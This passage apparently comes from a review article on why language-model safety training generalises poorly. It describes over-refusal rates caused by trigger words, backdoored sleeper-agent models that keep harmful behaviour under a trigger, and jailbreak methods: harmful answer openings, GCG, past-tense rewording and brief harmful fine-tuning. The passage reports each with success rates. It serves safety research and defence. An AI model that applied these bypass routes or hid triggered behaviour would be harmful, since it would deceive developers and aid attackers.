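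Li and colleagues also tested the effect of trigger words by asking models whether harmless prompts were injections. Of 113 prompts containing words common in attacks, the undefended Llama model wrongly flagged 7.1%, the StruQ version 12.4% and the SecAlign version 15.9%. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, but SecAlign lowered it to zero. The abstract's claim that a trigger word can increase false refusals by up to 50% is about separate detectors, not these models, and it compares prompts that contain the words with a different set of prompts that don't.

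Removing the words from the same prompts is a better control. Doing so reduced false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8% for the Protect AI detector, but only from 58.5% to 47.7% for LakeraGuard, so LakeraGuard must have been reacting mostly to something else.

The evidence that defended models reject unfamiliar topics is weaker still. Li and colleagues report lower exam scores after defensive training, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages they give for the trained models match the averages from the two-question prompts, so the position effect alone may again explain the lower scores.

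A developer who knows about a cue can often remove it, as Meta SecAlign's designers did by varying where injections appeared in the training data. But Wang and colleagues argue that finding and patching these shortcuts one at a time never ends, because new training data can always introduce another.

### Training that changes only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, look for the weakness in the answer instead of the prompt. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes, and call this shallow safety alignment. If $x$ is a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer that begins with the token $h_1$, the probability of the whole answer is

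$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring this probability to zero by making the first token impossible and changing nothing else. An attacker who gets the model past that token may receive the rest of the answer. Preference training can take the same shortcut, because its loss depends on the log-probability of the whole undesired answer. In the earlier SecAlign example, where that log-probability fell by 20, the entire fall could have come from the first token.

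To find out where safety training had acted, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared each safety-trained model with its base version, which had no safety training. At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity is zero when both models make the same predictions for the next token, and grows as the predictions diverge. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much larger over the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

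Changing the opening of the answer also had a large effect on how often the models gave harmful content. The base Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues made it begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they began the safety-trained model's answer with tokens from a harmful one, it went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time with five tokens and 57.0% with 40.

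Their repair trains the model to recover. Each example joins a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal $r$, so that the model practises stopping partway through. With $x'$ and $y'$ for ordinary requests and the original model's answers to them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

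Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. $k$ was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these harmful examples along with ordinary examples.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
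| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair nearly eliminated the attack that its training data imitated, but GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Shallow alignment helps explain why GCG works, since GCG targets the opening of the answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Nasr and colleagues bypassed Circuit Breakers every time, even though that defence also acts throughout the answer.

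*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the shallowness to gradients that concentrate on early tokens during training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so once it begins a harmful answer, it tends to continue. The paper calls deeper alignment "helpful but incomplete" and proposes training models to recover from harmful text inserted at whichever of several random points is most damaging.

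Changing the training can make its effect last further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted harmful openings better.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses the shallowness. The model first writes an explicit decision about the request, and training focuses on getting that decision right. The paper reports that the decision controls the rest of the reply and that attackers can no longer bypass it by resampling with different settings. An attacker who can write the beginning of the answer could still try to overwrite the decision, although training also made the reply that follows safer.

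A model with shallow alignment may still detect harm later in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, even when the model hadn't stopped generating harmful text, and the distinction became clearer as the answers grew longer.

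### Unwanted behaviour that survives training

Adversarial training may teach a model when to hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, then trained them to stop the same bad behaviour on other prompts that had elicited it. The behaviour stopped on those prompts but continued when the trigger was present. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, their result shows that adversarial training can fail this way, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

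Qi and colleagues produced a similar contrast with much less data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily have mistaken this for a fairly safe model.

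Sheshadri and colleagues weakened backdoors without knowing the triggers, which is some evidence that training can change behaviour never observed during training. They perturbed the models' activations, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' training depended on finding prompts that produced the bad behaviour.

In models without a planted backdoor, fine-tuning can reveal what safety training left in place. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, but after six training steps on 100 harmful examples, it did so for 87.9%. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model much about 11 kinds of harm, so most of the ability was probably there already. In a longer run, a penalty mainly on changes to the first five tokens of the answer kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. This links the surviving behaviour to shallow alignment, because the model's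 safety depended largely on those opening tokens.

In a less artificial example, Addepalli and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused harmful questions when asked them directly. But when they showed it a harmful answer, it wrote questions that drew harmful answers from other models and from GPT-4o itself. Learning to refuse harmful questions had not taught it to refuse to write questions from harmful answers.

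A defender of adversarial training can reply that a model should keep most of this knowledge, because it needs to know how poisons work to answer a worried parent and how attacks work to help a security team. Robustness then depends on whether the model applies its rule for using this knowledge to requests it has never seen.

### Whether recognition can become a general rule

The strongest evidence that robustness can carry over to unseen attacks comes from training on better attacks. The SecPO model of Chen and colleagues resisted attacks found by search methods that were absent from its training, and even instructions written onto images. A model that had only memorised the wording of its training attacks should not have resisted these.

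Harmless examples that resemble attacks may help because the model can't rely on wording alone if it should obey the same words in one place but not in another. Wang and colleagues used swapped examples of this kind, which more than doubled the share of hijacking attacks the model resisted. Li and colleagues recommend adding harmless prompts that look like attacks, which IH-Challenge already does to limit over-refusal.

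A clearer boundary between instructions and data could make the intended rule easier to learn. Wang and colleagues marked the boundary with a gap in the position numbers. If the system message ends at position $k$, the user's text starts at $k+1+d$ instead of $k+1$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. On Llama, this nearly doubled resistance to extraction attacks but raised resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%, much less than the swapped examples did. On Gemma-2-9B, hijacking resistance rose from 37% to 50%. Performance on ordinary inputs was about the same as after standard fine-tuning. The method offers little protection against jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user and is already in the user's part of the input.

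A more ambitious remedy is to train a model to reason explicitly about the rules before answering, which might help it apply them to requests unlike any in its training. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies, yet rewriting requests as past-tense questions still worked for about four-fifths of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that in successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about history. Many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest, so reasoning may have limited the harm without producing more refusals.

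These were early reasoning models, and later results are better but harder to interpret. The reasoning-based defence against injections in the previous section did well against adaptive attacks, but its training also included successful injections, so its robustness can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

The explanations overlap, but some experiments can separate them. If missing coverage is the main problem, training on past-tense requests should protect against them but do little against unrelated rewordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed the first half of this prediction. If the main problem is reliance on surface cues, a harmless input that carries the cue should provoke a refusal, and an instruction's source should matter less than its wording or position. Wang and colleagues' swaps and Li and colleagues' Mistral results support this.

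If alignment is shallow, recovery training should help most against attacks that control the opening of the answer. Attack success fell much more for harmful openings than for GCG, which fits this prediction, but the training data also resembled the harmful-opening attack more closely. Past-tense requests would be a better test because they don't force an opening. If the model still answered them after recovery training, shallow alignment would not be the main reason for that weakness.

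In an ordinary model, hidden behaviour is hard to distinguish from poor coverage in training, since in either case some untried prompt should work. A planted backdoor makes it possible to tell them apart because the experimenter knows the trigger. If training removes the behaviour, the trigger should gradually lose its effect even though no training prompt contains it. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, the trigger did not lose its effect.

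To test whether reasoning about the rules makes a model more robust to unseen attacks, a developer could train two versions of the model on the same attacks, one that reasons about the rules and one that doesn't, and compare them on rewordings that neither has seen. If reasoning helps, the version that reasons should refuse more of the harmful requests and still answer harmless requests worded in the same way. The o1 results can't show whether reasoning helps, because there is no version of o1 with the same training and no reasoning.
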